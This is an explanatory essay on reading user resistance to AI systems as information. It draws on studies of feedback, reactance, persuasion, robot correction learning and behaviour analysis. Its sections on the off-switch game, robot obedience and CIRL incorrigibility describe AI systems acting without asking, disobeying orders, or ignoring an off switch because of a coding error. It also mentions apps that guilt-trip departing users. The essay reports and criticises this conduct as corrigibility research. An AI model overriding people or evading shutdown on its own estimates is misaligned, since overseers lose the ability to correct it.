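# User resistance to AI systems: when to read it as information rather than an obstacle

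## What user resistance is and the ways a system can respond

User resistance is any sign that a person does not want what an AI system is doing or proposing. The people who build and run the system can treat resistance as an obstacle and look for ways around it, or as evidence that the system's goal, method or timing is wrong.

A fitness assistant on a phone sends its third reminder of the day to go for a run, and the person swipes it away. They may be tired, ill or in a meeting, or they may have run that morning and left the phone at home. They may have lost interest in running months ago, or never had any and have the assistant because it came with an employer's health scheme. The log looks the same in every case. One can calculate how much a single swipe should change the system's estimate of what the person wants, but only after deciding which explanations to consider.

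### Forms of resistance and how visible they are

A refusal is when a person declines a particular thing the system has offered or asked for, for example by swiping it away. Systems can easily record when the person refused and which button they pressed, but this doesn't show why. Rating buttons add little information. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), a paper on training language models from users' behaviour, cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs up or down.

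Pushback is resistance that a person expresses in words during a task, such as "I already ran this morning" or "the tracker didn't save it". It gives a system more information than any other form of resistance. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used four categories of feedback: the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, says it is wrong and how to fix it, or asks for something the answer left out. They labelled 109 chatbot conversations by hand. In the longer ones, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, found only 36% of the feedback they had labelled in the same conversations. Newer models may well do better.

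A system that misses a user's resistance is less likely to fix the problem. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise answers that users had objected to in 1,000 real conversations, once with the objection and once without. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time with the objection and 70% without it. These figures are approximate, because a second model did the scoring and agreed only weakly with human checkers on these conversations. On answers in which the researchers had planted errors, it agreed strongly with the checkers, and the gap was narrower, at 96% with the objection and 86% without. The researchers had also filtered out about half of the objections because they would not apply to everyone asking the same thing, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. That filter makes sense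 for training a general model, but many of the objections it removes would be useful to a fitness assistant.

Disengagement covers ignoring prompts, answering less, saying goodbye, leaving and cancelling. Cancelling is as visible as refusing, but silent abandonment, where the person leaves without any signal, is the hardest form of resistance to see. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) examines customers who wait for a human agent in a chat window and leave without closing it. At one American telecommunications company, 71.3% of the customers who gave up did so silently. Companies can't tell some of these customers from those who got their answer and never wrote back by looking at timestamps alone, and as far as Castellanos and colleagues know, every company counts the uncertain cases as served.

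Conversations with AI systems, too, often don't show how users responded to advice. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes. In 49 of them, the user wrote nothing relevant after the advice, so nobody knows whether they bought something, gave up or went elsewhere. In another episode, the user rejected the suggested accommodation as too expensive and too far away.

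The last form of resistance is distress, in which a person becomes upset, frightened or angry while using the system. A text-based system can detect this only from what the person types and when, and a distressed person may stop typing. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025), a study of the crisis counselling service Crisis Text Line, counts every conversation that the person in crisis abandons as unsuccessful. Some of those people may have left because they felt better, but for people in crisis, assuming failure is more cautious than the guess the contact centres make about much the same silence.

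### Four responses

Once a system has registered some resistance, it can do one of four things. The table applies them to the swipe.

| Response | What the fitness assistant does next | When that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Sends a fourth, louder reminder, or takes away a streak of points for skipping | The person would agree afterwards that the pressure was worth it |
| Yield | Stops all reminders | The person wants no help with this at all |
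| Change the means | Sends one reminder in the morning, or suggests a walk | The person still wants to get fitter, but not like this |
| Reconsider the goal | Finds out whether the person still wants to get fitter, and drops or replaces the goal if not | The goal was wrong, has lapsed, or was never theirs |

A system can override a refusal by repeating the request or by making it harder to refuse. Some companion apps, for example, respond to a user's goodbye with messages that play on the user's guilt.

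A system's goal is the outcome it pursues, and its means is the way it pursues that outcome. The same aim can be both, because a goal can serve a higher goal. In *Rebels for a Reason*, Schumpe and Leander (2025) describe people's goals as a hierarchy of this kind, in which running serves fitness and fitness may serve keeping up with one's children. Someone can reject running and still keep the higher goals. A claim that a user rejected the goal therefore needs to specify which goal.

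"Respect the user" rules out most overriding, but it does not determine which of the other three responses to choose, since each respects something different. Yielding respects what the person wants now, but it fails someone who set up the reminders because they knew they would be less willing by eight in the evening. Changing the means respects the aim they stated earlier, but if they have since dropped that aim, it still ignores them, even if more politely. Reconsidering the goal respects their authority to decide what the goal should be, but it requires a conversation they may not want to have.

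Asking users why they resisted has drawbacks. In *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025) had participants talk with a health agent about a time they had not followed through on a healthy habit. The questions were meant to correct the agent's model of the user before it gave more support. Multiple-choice questions seemed to limit how fully people could explain themselves, while open questions allowed more detail but took more time and effort. The researchers also warn that such questioning can leave people feeling guilty or judged. An assistant that asked for an explanation after every dismissal would therefore give users another reason to dismiss it.

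### Who chose the goal

The appropriate response often depends on whether the user or someone else chose the goal. If the user installed the assistant and typed in "run three times a week", dismissing a reminder is probably an objection to the hour or the nagging, and the assistant can refer back to the user's own words. An imposed goal is one that the operator or developer set without the user choosing it, so the assistant has no such words to refer to. The user may then be objecting to the goal itself, which better timing won't resolve.

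Many Chinese universities require students to log runs on a phone app. Guo (2024), in *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps*, surveyed 449 first- and second-year students at one such university. Students who felt that the requirement threatened their freedom reported more anger and negative thoughts about it, and students with those reactions tended to have worse attitudes to the running and less intention to do it. These are correlations from a single questionnaire, so they don't establish causation. Guo also cites earlier reports of students hiring other students to run for them. The app presumably records those runs as the student's own, so this form of resistance would appear in the data as compliance.

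An imposed goal can still be a good one. Guo points to evidence that the running programmes improve students' fitness. But users have not agreed to an imposed goal beforehand, so anyone who claims "they will thank us later" has to support that claim. A goal the user chose can also become an imposed one. If someone has lost interest in a January resolution by June, an assistant that still holds them to it is imposing it.

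### Reactance

Psychologists have long studied the anger that Guo measured, under the name reactance. Jack Brehm, who named it, proposed in 1966 that when people feel that someone is threatening or removing a freedom they believe they have, they enter an unpleasant state that pushes them to get it back. Reactance can lead people to do what they have just been told not to do, and the forbidden option tends to become more attractive. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, add that this can happen even when the advice is in the person's own interest. A campaign then sometimes has a "boomerang effect" and increases the behaviour it was meant to reduce.

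Machines can provoke reactance too. Roubroeks, Ham and Midden (2010), in *The Dominant Robot*, had participants program a washing machine while a robot gave them advice in either mildly or strongly threatening language. The strongly threatening advice produced more reactance and more attempts to restore the lost freedom. Participants were angriest when the robot used this language and also stated a goal that differed from their own. Tone and goal both mattered, so a designer cannot tell from anger alone which of the two to fix.

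A system can respond to resistance by changing only its tone. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) gave 158 people scenarios in which they were about to make an inadvisable choice, such as ordering a burger and fries, and a chatbot tried to dissuade them. Polite suggestions caused less reactance than blunt instructions and were more persuasive, though participants found them dull. In a third version, the chatbot let its disapproval slip, as if by accident, and then corrected itself. Participants found this funnier and more engaging, but it also provoked reactance. They were only imagining these situations, so the effects may differ in real life. The chatbot had the same aim in all three versions, so a drop in resistance after a change of wording is weak evidence that a system is now pursuing the right aim.

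Reactance also makes resistance harder to read as information. A person who snaps at advice has shown that they feel pushed, but the advice may still be good. Schumpe and Leander suggest offering the person another way to reach a goal they already have instead of telling them to stop. In one line of experiments they describe, researchers lowered thrill-seekers' willingness to support political violence by showing them a peaceful but exciting way to advance the same cause. The fitness assistant might suggest a Saturday game of football to someone who dismisses solitary runs. The method requires knowing what the person wants, and a persuader with quite different aims could use it just as well.

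### Resistance as an obstacle: the donation study

A study of charity appeals is the best example of the friction reading in its plainest research form. It used data from *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019), which paired online workers for 1,017 typed conversations and randomly assigned one person in each pair to persuade the other. The persuader received tips on persuasion strategies and tried to get the other person to donate part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. The other person knew only that they would be discussing a charity. Of the people being persuaded, 54% donated. The dataset, PersuasionForGood, was meant to help researchers build a dialogue system that could do the persuading.

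Wang and colleagues had concentrated on the persuaders. In *Understanding User Resistance Strategies in Persuasive Conversations*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2020) studied the people who resisted, because they thought a persuasive system has to understand and address resistance. They took their categories from Fransen and colleagues, who sort resistance into four families: avoiding the message, contesting it, processing it in a biased way, and reinforcing one's own position ("empowerment"). Tian (2022) reports what two trained annotators found in a master's thesis with the same title.

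| How the person resisted | Example | Lines | Conversations with a donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | "Let's leave it at that" | 127 | 20 of 93 |
| Weighting attributes (a form of biased processing) | Asks whether the money will buy an executive a yacht | 116 | 21 of 79 |
| Self-assertion (a form of empowerment) | "This is all I can afford" | 114 | 13 of 82 |
| Contesting the content | Says the charity does not sound very good | 84 | 16 of 68 |
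| Attitude bolstering (a form of empowerment) | Says one should not burn oneself to warm others | 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Contesting the strategy | Tells the persuader that pushiness makes a poor salesperson | 1 | 0 of 1 |

Only 22% of the conversations with any resistance ended in a donation. Tian concludes that resistance has an important effect on the result, but it is at least as likely that people who did not want to give said so and then did not give. Tian advises matching the reply to the objection: evidence of the charity's credibility may ease a worry about where the money goes, while self-assertion is hard to shift. A classifier trained on the labels labeled about 67% of its test lines correctly, and Tian planned to build it into a dialogue system for "more efficient persuasion".

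This work is useful because the original dataset grouped all these replies together as negative reactions, and a system that cannot distinguish a question about the accounts from an outright refusal will answer both badly. A worried donor may want to see the accounts. A system could also use the same classifier to decide when to stop asking, and Fransen and colleagues intended their framework partly to help vulnerable people resist unwanted persuasion. The stakes in the experiment were also low, with an average donation of 35 cents.

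A follow-up study, *RESPER* (Dutt, Sinha and colleagues, 2021), relabelled 530 of the conversations with seven resisting strategies. These strategies were better predictors of whether the person would donate than the persuader's strategies were, which supports reading resistance as information rather than an obstacle. The most common of the seven was asking for information, such as what share of the money reaches the children. Dutt and colleagues count this as resistance because sceptical people do it, but careful donors do it too.

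None of these studies examines whether the person was right to refuse. Any donation counts as a success, so the scheme has no label for someone who is short of money and whom the persuader should leave alone. One of Tian's examples of self-assertion comes from a person who declines to raise a 60-cent donation, so even a donor can be labelled as resisting. The goal was also imposed on the people being persuaded, who had not sought out an appeal. In all 447 lines, the annotators found only one objection to the persuader's method, the remark about pushiness. One example was too few for a classifier to learn from, so Tian merged that category into "contesting the content" before training. The resulting system would have no way to detect when a person objects to how it is asking.

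## How a correction can reveal a mistaken goal

A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee to a table, and the person sitting next to it pushes the arm down because they think the cup is too high. The most common way to control robots that work near people is impedance control, in which the arm gives way like a spring when pushed and returns to its old path when released. This is safe, but the person has to keep pushing because the robot's plan has not changed. Similarly, a fitness assistant may go quiet when the user swipes away a reminder, then send the same one the next evening.

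People often push a robot on purpose because they think it is doing something wrong. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) treats such a push as evidence of what the person wants, which the robot can use to change how it does the rest of the task. The paper's mathematics makes explicit what a system has to assume before it can learn anything from a correction.

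### Learning from a push

The robot scores each path by its features, which are measurable properties such as how close the cup stays to the table. Each feature has a weight, and θ (theta) stands for the whole list of weights:

reward = θ · features − λ × (force of the push)²

The dot means that the robot multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The last term reflects that people would rather not push at all, and λ (lambda) sets how much they mind. The person knows the weights, θ, but the robot has only an estimate of them and plans the path that scores best under that estimate. The robot's goal is defined by its weights, and the path is only a means to that goal, so a person who objects to the path may have found a mistake in the weights.

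To learn from a push, the robot needs an observation model, which gives the probability of each possible push for each possible θ. Losey and colleagues assume that people tend to choose pushes that lead to a high reward, and that worse pushes are exponentially less likely. People can still make mistakes under this model, but costly mistakes are rare. Bayes' rule then tells the robot how to revise its beliefs, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

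P(θ given the push) ∝ P(the push given θ) × P(θ)

Suppose an engineer assumes instead that a given push is equally likely whatever the person wants. This is a uniform likelihood, and it treats the push as noise. P(the push given θ) is then the same for every θ, so updating on the push leaves the robot's beliefs unchanged, however hard or often the person pushes. A system that treats resistance only as friction makes this assumption, even if nobody wrote it down.

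A push lasts only a moment, but θ scores whole paths, so the robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and takes the result as the path the person had in mind. Let D be the features of this corrected path minus those of the planned path. Under the better observation model, and after an approximation that makes the calculation fast enough to run while the arm is moving, the log-likelihood is θ · D plus terms that do not depend on θ. Weights fit the push well if they score the corrected path far above the planned one.

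On its own, this would favour ever larger weights. The robot therefore also assumes that the true θ is probably near its old estimate, with a bell curve of variance α (alpha) around it. The best new estimate is the θ that maximises

θ · D − |θ − old θ|² / 2α

The slope of this expression is D − (θ − old θ)/α. Setting the slope to zero gives the update rule:

new θ = old θ + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

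The weight on a feature goes up if the corrected path has more of that feature than the planned one, and down if it has less. A larger α makes each correction change the weights more.

In an invented example with two features, closeness to the table and tilt of the cup, α is 1. The robot starts with a weight of 0 on closeness, so height doesn't affect its plan, and −0.5 on tilt, so it plans paths that keep the cup upright. Its planned path scores 0.2 for closeness and 0 for tilt. The person pushes the arm down and accidentally twists its wrist a little, and the corrected path scores 0.7 and 0.2. Closeness has risen by 0.5 and tilt by 0.2, so the new weights are 0.5 and −0.3.

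Because the robot's goal now includes staying close to the table, it will also carry the cup low over a second table without another push. In simulations, Losey and colleagues compared this method with a robot that adopted the bent path but left its weights unchanged, and so kept its mistaken goal. That robot needed more corrections because each push fixed only part of the path.

### Accidental parts of a correction

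The robot in the example also learned something false. Its weight on tilt went from −0.5 to −0.3, so it now gives less priority to keeping the coffee in the cup, only because the person's hand slipped. The person will have to push again to undo this, and that push may also include accidental movement.

To fix this, Losey and colleagues have the robot assume that each push is meant to correct one feature. The robot puts all features on a comparable scale and updates only the one that changed the most. In the example, closeness changed by 0.5 and tilt by 0.2, so the new weights are 0.5 and −0.5, and the cup stays upright. The person can still correct the tilt with a later push. In a simulation with a clumsy user, the robot needed corrections at an average of 3.56 time steps when it updated one feature at a time, compared with 5.24 when it updated all of them at once.

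The researchers tested both ideas with people and a real robot arm. In the first study, ten participants each worked with a learning robot and one that used impedance control. The arm carried a cup but tilted it, held it too high or passed it over a laptop, and participants had to correct it by hand. They pushed the learning robot with less force and for less time, and its path was closer to the right one. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other robot. They did not find it significantly more predictable, and one said it sometimes seemed to switch into another mode after a hard enough push.

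A robot that cannot learn was bound to do badly on questions about learning, so the more useful finding is that pushes from untrained users contain enough information for the method to work. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers chose the right behaviour and showed it to participants beforehand, all ten participants had technical backgrounds, and the robot already had the feature it needed for each task.

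In the second study, twelve participants compared the two update rules. When both the height and the tilt were wrong, updating one feature at a time gave a better final estimate of θ. When only the height was wrong, this rule protected the tilt weight better, but the robot learned the height less accurately. Across both tasks, the rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. They knew which rule the robot was using, which may have affected their ratings. The choice of rule made no significant difference to how long or how hard they pushed.

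The same problem arises when people correct a system in words. Someone who replies "not now, I'm exhausted, and that route is boring" mentions timing, effort and the route, but may object to only one of them.

### From pushes to refusals

A refusal in a conversation or on a phone has no force or direction to measure, but Bayes' rule applies in the same way. Suppose the fitness assistant considers three explanations for a refused reminder: the timing is bad, running is the wrong plan for getting fitter, or the person does not want to get fitter. The numbers in this example are invented.

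| Explanation | Before any refusal | Chance of three refusals at different hours | After those three refusals | Chance of one refusal at a busy hour | After that one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad timing | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.49 |
| Wrong plan | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Unwanted goal | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

To account for the three refusals, the assistant multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.05, 0.15 and 0.16. It then divides each result by their sum, 0.36, to get the probabilities in the fourth column. Bad timing has dropped from the most likely explanation to the least likely, because someone who only dislikes the hour would probably have accepted one of the other times.

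One refusal at a busy hour provides almost no evidence about which explanation is true, because a busy person is likely to refuse whichever one is. A refusal is stronger evidence when the explanations differ more in how likely they make it, so one calm "no" on a free Saturday morning can be stronger evidence than three annoyed swipes at busy times.

After three refusals, there is still a 56% chance that the person wants to get fitter, so the assistant should not drop the goal. But there is an 86% chance that timing is not the problem, so moving the reminder again is a poor choice. It would be better to ask whether the person still wants to get fitter, or to offer something other than a run. The assistant would learn little from sending the same reminder a fourth time, because another refusal is likely under both of the leading explanations.

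Even a perfectly rational user doesn't remove this ambiguity. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a machine deciding which of two candidate goals is the true one, when every action that is best under the true goal is also best under the other. It proves that seeing one such action can't make the machine certain of the true goal, even if the machine assumes that people never err. To tell the goals apart, the machine needs a situation in which they call for different actions.

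A system can also go wrong by treating related corrections as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table. The person can push only one arm at a time, so they push one away from the wet patch, which squeezes the bag, and then move the other to fix that. A robot that interprets the first push alone will conclude that the person wants the bag squeezed. Li and colleagues found that users conveyed what they wanted better when the robot interpreted the whole sequence together than when it interpreted each correction alone or looked only at the final path.

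In the fitness example, the likelihood of 0.1 for bad timing is about 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46, which makes sense only if the three reminders came at different hours. If they all arrived during one long meeting, the three swipes are closer to a single refusal. Counting them as one, with likelihoods of 0.46 for bad timing, 0.79 for the wrong plan and 0.93 for an unwanted goal, gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.28. The unwanted goal goes from the most likely explanation to the least likely.

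### The off-switch game

So far, the system has learned from a refusal after the fact. It also has to decide whether to give people the chance to refuse. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this with a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, who knows whether U is positive or negative. It has three options:

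- Act at once and bypass the person. This is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it or switches the robot off.

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every loss replaced by zero. This is never less than E[U] or 0, so the robot has no reason to disable its off switch.

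Suppose the robot believes U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person prevents the bad outcomes. So even a robot that expects the action to be good does better by letting the person refuse it, and it needs no separate rule to obey.

This result depends on the robot's uncertainty. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9, so it gains very little by waiting. If it is certain, it gains nothing by waiting, and any chance that the person will make a mistake is a reason to act without them.

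The value of waiting also depends on the person choosing according to U. If they press the switch at random half the time, waiting is worth only 1, less than the 2 from acting. This is the uniform likelihood again, under which the robot treats refusals as noise and has no reason to wait for them.

Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is safer to correct but less useful, and it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. Their game also assumes that waiting has no downside, although frequent questions put people off.

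### People who err

People sometimes refuse things that would be good for them. Suppose the person in the last example makes the right decision with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth 6p − 4(1 − p), or 10p − 4, which is more than the 2 from acting only if p is above 0.6. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as here, the robot should wait if the person is more likely to be right than the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so nobody would want the car to offer the child an off switch.

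*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general result about a robot that receives a series of orders. If people sometimes give bad orders, a robot that works out their preferences from those orders can do better for them than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns more, it follows orders less often, until it follows only those that are best for the person.

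This is the best theoretical case for overriding a user, but it is easy to misuse. The robot compares its own chance of being right with the person's, and it estimates both. An overconfident system that also regards its users as lazy or impulsive will conclude that it should ignore them, and the calculation includes no check for this error. The proof by Milli and colleagues also assumes that the robot has a correct model of people.

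A person who reasons perfectly can still be wrong to refuse because they lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting someone's files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two the code works on. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for the old system is worth +3 there and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. Code for the new system is worth +5 there and −5 on the old one, which it crashes.

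If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs the old-system code without asking and asks only about the new-system code, the average rises to 7/4. When the assistant always asks, the person has to turn down some good proposals because they can't tell which ones are dangerous.

The case for asking less in this version of the game depends on the assistant being unable to tell the person which code it has. If it could, the person would approve exactly the two combinations that work, for an average of 2, which is better than either policy. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can tell the person everything it has observed, the person can safely make all the decisions. A system that thinks a user is refusing out of ignorance should therefore first try telling them what it knows.

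### Wants the model has no feature for

Someone might dismiss an assistant's evening reminders to run because the route feels unsafe after dark. If the assistant models the person's preferences using only time, distance and speed, it can't represent that reason. It will fit the refusals to those features and may infer that the person wants shorter runs.

Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models of human preferences had too many or too few features. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they should have, but still learned to do better than if they had always followed orders. Robots with missing features obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. The researchers therefore recommend erring toward too many features.

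One example shows why missing features lead to disobedience. A robot can choose among three actions that score −1, 0 and 1 on both of the features it considers. No weighting of those features makes the middle action the single best choice. If resting, walking and running scored this way on effort and calories, an assistant could not explain why someone would ask for a walk, and it would treat a sensible request as a mistake.

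A robot can test for this problem. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders while checking how often its own model would have led it to do the same, treating each order as if it were the first. If the model's choices often differed from the orders, the robot concluded that it was probably missing something and kept obeying. When features were missing, this did better than trusting the model, and it did just as well when none were missing.

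Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, deal with the same problem by discounting corrections that the robot cannot explain. The robot compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed its features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup lower will push straight down. If they push mostly sideways and the cup happens to drop, they probably want something else. The update rule becomes

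new θ = old θ + α × w × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

where w is the probability that the robot's features explain the push. When w is 1, the robot learns as before, and when w is 0, it learns nothing.

In a study with twelve participants, this method reduced mistaken learning when people corrected something the robot had no feature for, and did no significant harm when the robot had the right feature. Participants also noticed less unwanted learning, but they did not feel that the robot understood them better. This makes sense, because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't tell it what the right thing is.

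The method can also fail when a known feature happens to explain the correction. Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to guide the robot arm so that it kept coffee away from their bodies, a preference the robot had no feature for. Some of them also happened to steer clear of a laptop, so the robot's estimate assigned high confidence to avoiding the laptop as their goal. The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

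When a correction makes no sense, the robot in Milli and colleagues' test obeys it, while the robot in Bobu and colleagues' method keeps its old beliefs. When a person refuses something, a system can do both by stopping what it is doing and putting off any conclusion about what the person wants. Even if the system discounts the refusal as evidence, that doesn't justify ignoring the instruction to stop.

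Another solution is to stop listing features in advance. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) trains neural networks to score the person's movement higher than slightly altered versions of it. The robot learned more accurately than with earlier methods, especially on tasks nobody had planned for. But as Bobu and colleagues point out, a more flexible model can explain almost any single correction, so people need more varied evidence to tell when its explanation is wrong.

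### Wrong priors and faulty code

The fitness example started with a 0.2 probability that the user didn't want the goal. If the operator had imposed the goal and never considered that users might not want it, that probability would be 0, and no number of refusals could raise it, because zero times any likelihood is zero. After the same three refusals, the assistant would assign a probability of 0.25 to bad timing and 0.75 to the wrong plan. Each further refusal would make it more confident that it needed a better plan, so it would keep offering new plans to someone who wants none of them, which could look responsive from the outside.

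Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raises a similar objection to the off-switch game. The game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a general framework in which a machine serves a person whose preferences it has to learn. Carey argues that people most need an off switch when the machine's code contains a mistake, and that the same mistake can remove the machine's reason to obey.

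In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, making the robot calculate the risky action's value as either 2 or 54. The faulty robot is still uncertain, but both values exceed 1, so it ignores any order to take the safe action. In 5% of cases overall, this results in a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since the robot can never achieve more than 2, the person would be better off without it.

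Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. If the programmers instead make the switch shut the robot down automatically, the person can order the safe action and press the switch if the robot ignores the order. This plan is worth 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. It fails if the robot can avoid situations where the person could press the switch.

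Carey therefore wants a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly and that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. The machine should also have no incentive to remove or avoid it. For the fitness assistant, this would mean a "stop all reminders" button that works every time, whatever the assistant has concluded about what the person really wants.

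## Finding out what a refusal is for: lessons from behaviour analysis

Applied behaviour analysis (ABA) is a way of changing what people do by changing what happens just before and just after they do it. It is best known as a therapy for autistic children. About three quarters of certified behaviour analysts work with autistic people, according to a figure cited in *Effectiveness of an Enhanced Choice Model (ECM) Within a Differential Reinforcement* (Wooden, 2025).

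A behaviour analyst can run an experiment to find out what a refusal is for, whereas a robot that learns from pushes has to wait for someone to push it. But behaviour analysis has also relied heavily on a treatment that can end a refusal without anyone asking why it happened.

### How escape extinction works

A teacher puts a worksheet in front of a child, who pushes it away. The teacher gives up and clears the table. After that, the child pushes worksheets away more often. Behaviour analysts call this reinforcement, which means that the consequence of a behaviour makes it more likely to happen again. Here the consequence is escape from something unpleasant, but in other cases it could be attention or a toy.

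Extinction means that a behaviour no longer produces the consequence that kept it going. If a child screams for sweets, the parent stops handing them over. If a child pushes a worksheet away to escape it, the teacher makes sure that pushing no longer ends the work. This is called escape extinction. The teacher puts the sheet back and repeats the instruction. If the child still refuses, the teacher demonstrates, and may finally take the child's hand and move the pencil. Rajaraman, Hanley and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Escalation by Treating Dangerous Problem Behavior Within an Enhanced Choice Model*, report that 42 of 55 published uses of one treatment programme included this kind of physical guidance.

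Refusals can get worse before they stop. During this extinction burst, the child pushes harder and more often, and may also start hitting people or throwing things. The pushing will probably fade if the teacher holds out, but giving in at this point teaches the child that pushing harder works.

The teacher's chart now shows no pushing and almost complete compliance, so the procedure has succeeded by its own measure. The chart would look the same whether the worksheet was too hard, the print was too small or the child had toothache. A robot arm under impedance control also returns to its old path after a push, but the person can keep pushing. When escape extinction works, the child stops refusing, and the teacher loses the best sign that something was wrong with the worksheet.

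### Functional analysis

In a functional analysis, the therapist tests which consequence keeps a behaviour going. *Assessment and Treatment of Target Behavior Maintained by Social Avoidance* describes the basic procedure. At the start of a session, which often lasts five or ten minutes, the therapist withholds one possible reward, then provides it briefly each time the behaviour occurs. *Understanding Self-Restraint in Neurodevelopmental Conditions* lists four main conditions, which the therapist alternates and repeats.

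| Condition | What the adult does | What frequent pushing or hitting here would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Ignores the child, but responds briefly after the behaviour | The child does it to get attention |
| Demand | Gives the child tasks, but removes them briefly after the behaviour | The child does it to escape the task |
| Alone | Leaves the child with nobody to respond | The behaviour is rewarding in itself, for example as a sensation |
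| Play | Gives attention and toys, and asks for nothing | Little, since this is the comparison condition and the behaviour should be rare |

Therapists often add a test for toys or other objects. Comparing the conditions shows which explanation fits. A child who pushes worksheets away to escape them will do it mainly in the demand sessions, while a child who does it to bring the teacher over will do it mainly in the attention sessions. The second child may be happy to do the worksheet with the teacher sitting alongside.

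The two children need different responses, and the wrong one can make things worse. If the teacher sends both out of the room, the first child escapes the work, so the pushing will increase. If the teacher stays close and repeats the instruction every few seconds, the second child gets the attention they wanted.

*The functions of self-injurious behavior* (Iwata and colleagues, 1994) reports the largest early set of results, from functional analyses of 152 people with developmental disabilities who injured themselves. The analyses took 11 years and about 4,000 sessions, averaging six and a half hours per person. Escape from tasks or other unpleasant things was the most common explanation, accounting for 58 cases (38.1%). Attention, food or objects explained 40 cases, and sensation explained 39. Eight people had more than one reason, and seven sets of results could not be interpreted. A clinician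 who always assumed escape would have been wrong for more than half of these people.

The share of cases explained by escape varies with who is in the sample. *Chaining Differential Reinforcement of Compliance and Functional Communication Training* cites 25.9% across published cases of challenging behaviour. *Preliminary Data on Behavioral Profiles of Youth with Neurodevelopmental Disorders and Trauma*, a 2026 study of 21 young people, found escape in 42.9%. Even when the behaviour was simply not doing what an adult asked, escape was the explanation in only half of the published studies that Hurd, Nercesian and colleagues (2023) collected in *A Systematic Review on Functional Analysis of Noncompliance*.

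In a functional analysis, the therapist has to provoke the behaviour to study it, which is risky when the behaviour is dangerous. Rajaraman and colleagues reduced this risk by also responding to milder behaviour, such as whining, that tends to come with the dangerous kind. The behaviour may also fail to appear. Six of the 21 young people in the 2026 study had unclear results, often because they rarely or never did what the therapists were testing for.

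An assessment result of "escape" also doesn't explain what is wrong with the task. The task could be too difficult, too long or not worth the effort. *Cortical Vision Impairment (CVI)-informed assessment and treatment of challenging behavior* describes Adam, a child with impaired vision who misbehaved to escape demands. His caregiver prompted him through each task step by step, ignored or blocked the misbehaviour, and gave him a 30-second break when he cooperated. In a second version of the treatment, the breaks also included his favourite things and his mother's attention. A therapist who knows that a child wants to escape therefore still has to work out what to offer instead.

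### Teaching a better way to refuse

Once a therapist knows what a behaviour achieves, they can teach the person an easier and safer way to achieve it. This is called functional communication training. *Reducing behavior problems through functional communication training* (Carr and Durand, 1985) reports two experiments that tested it with children whose problems included aggression, tantrums and self-injury.

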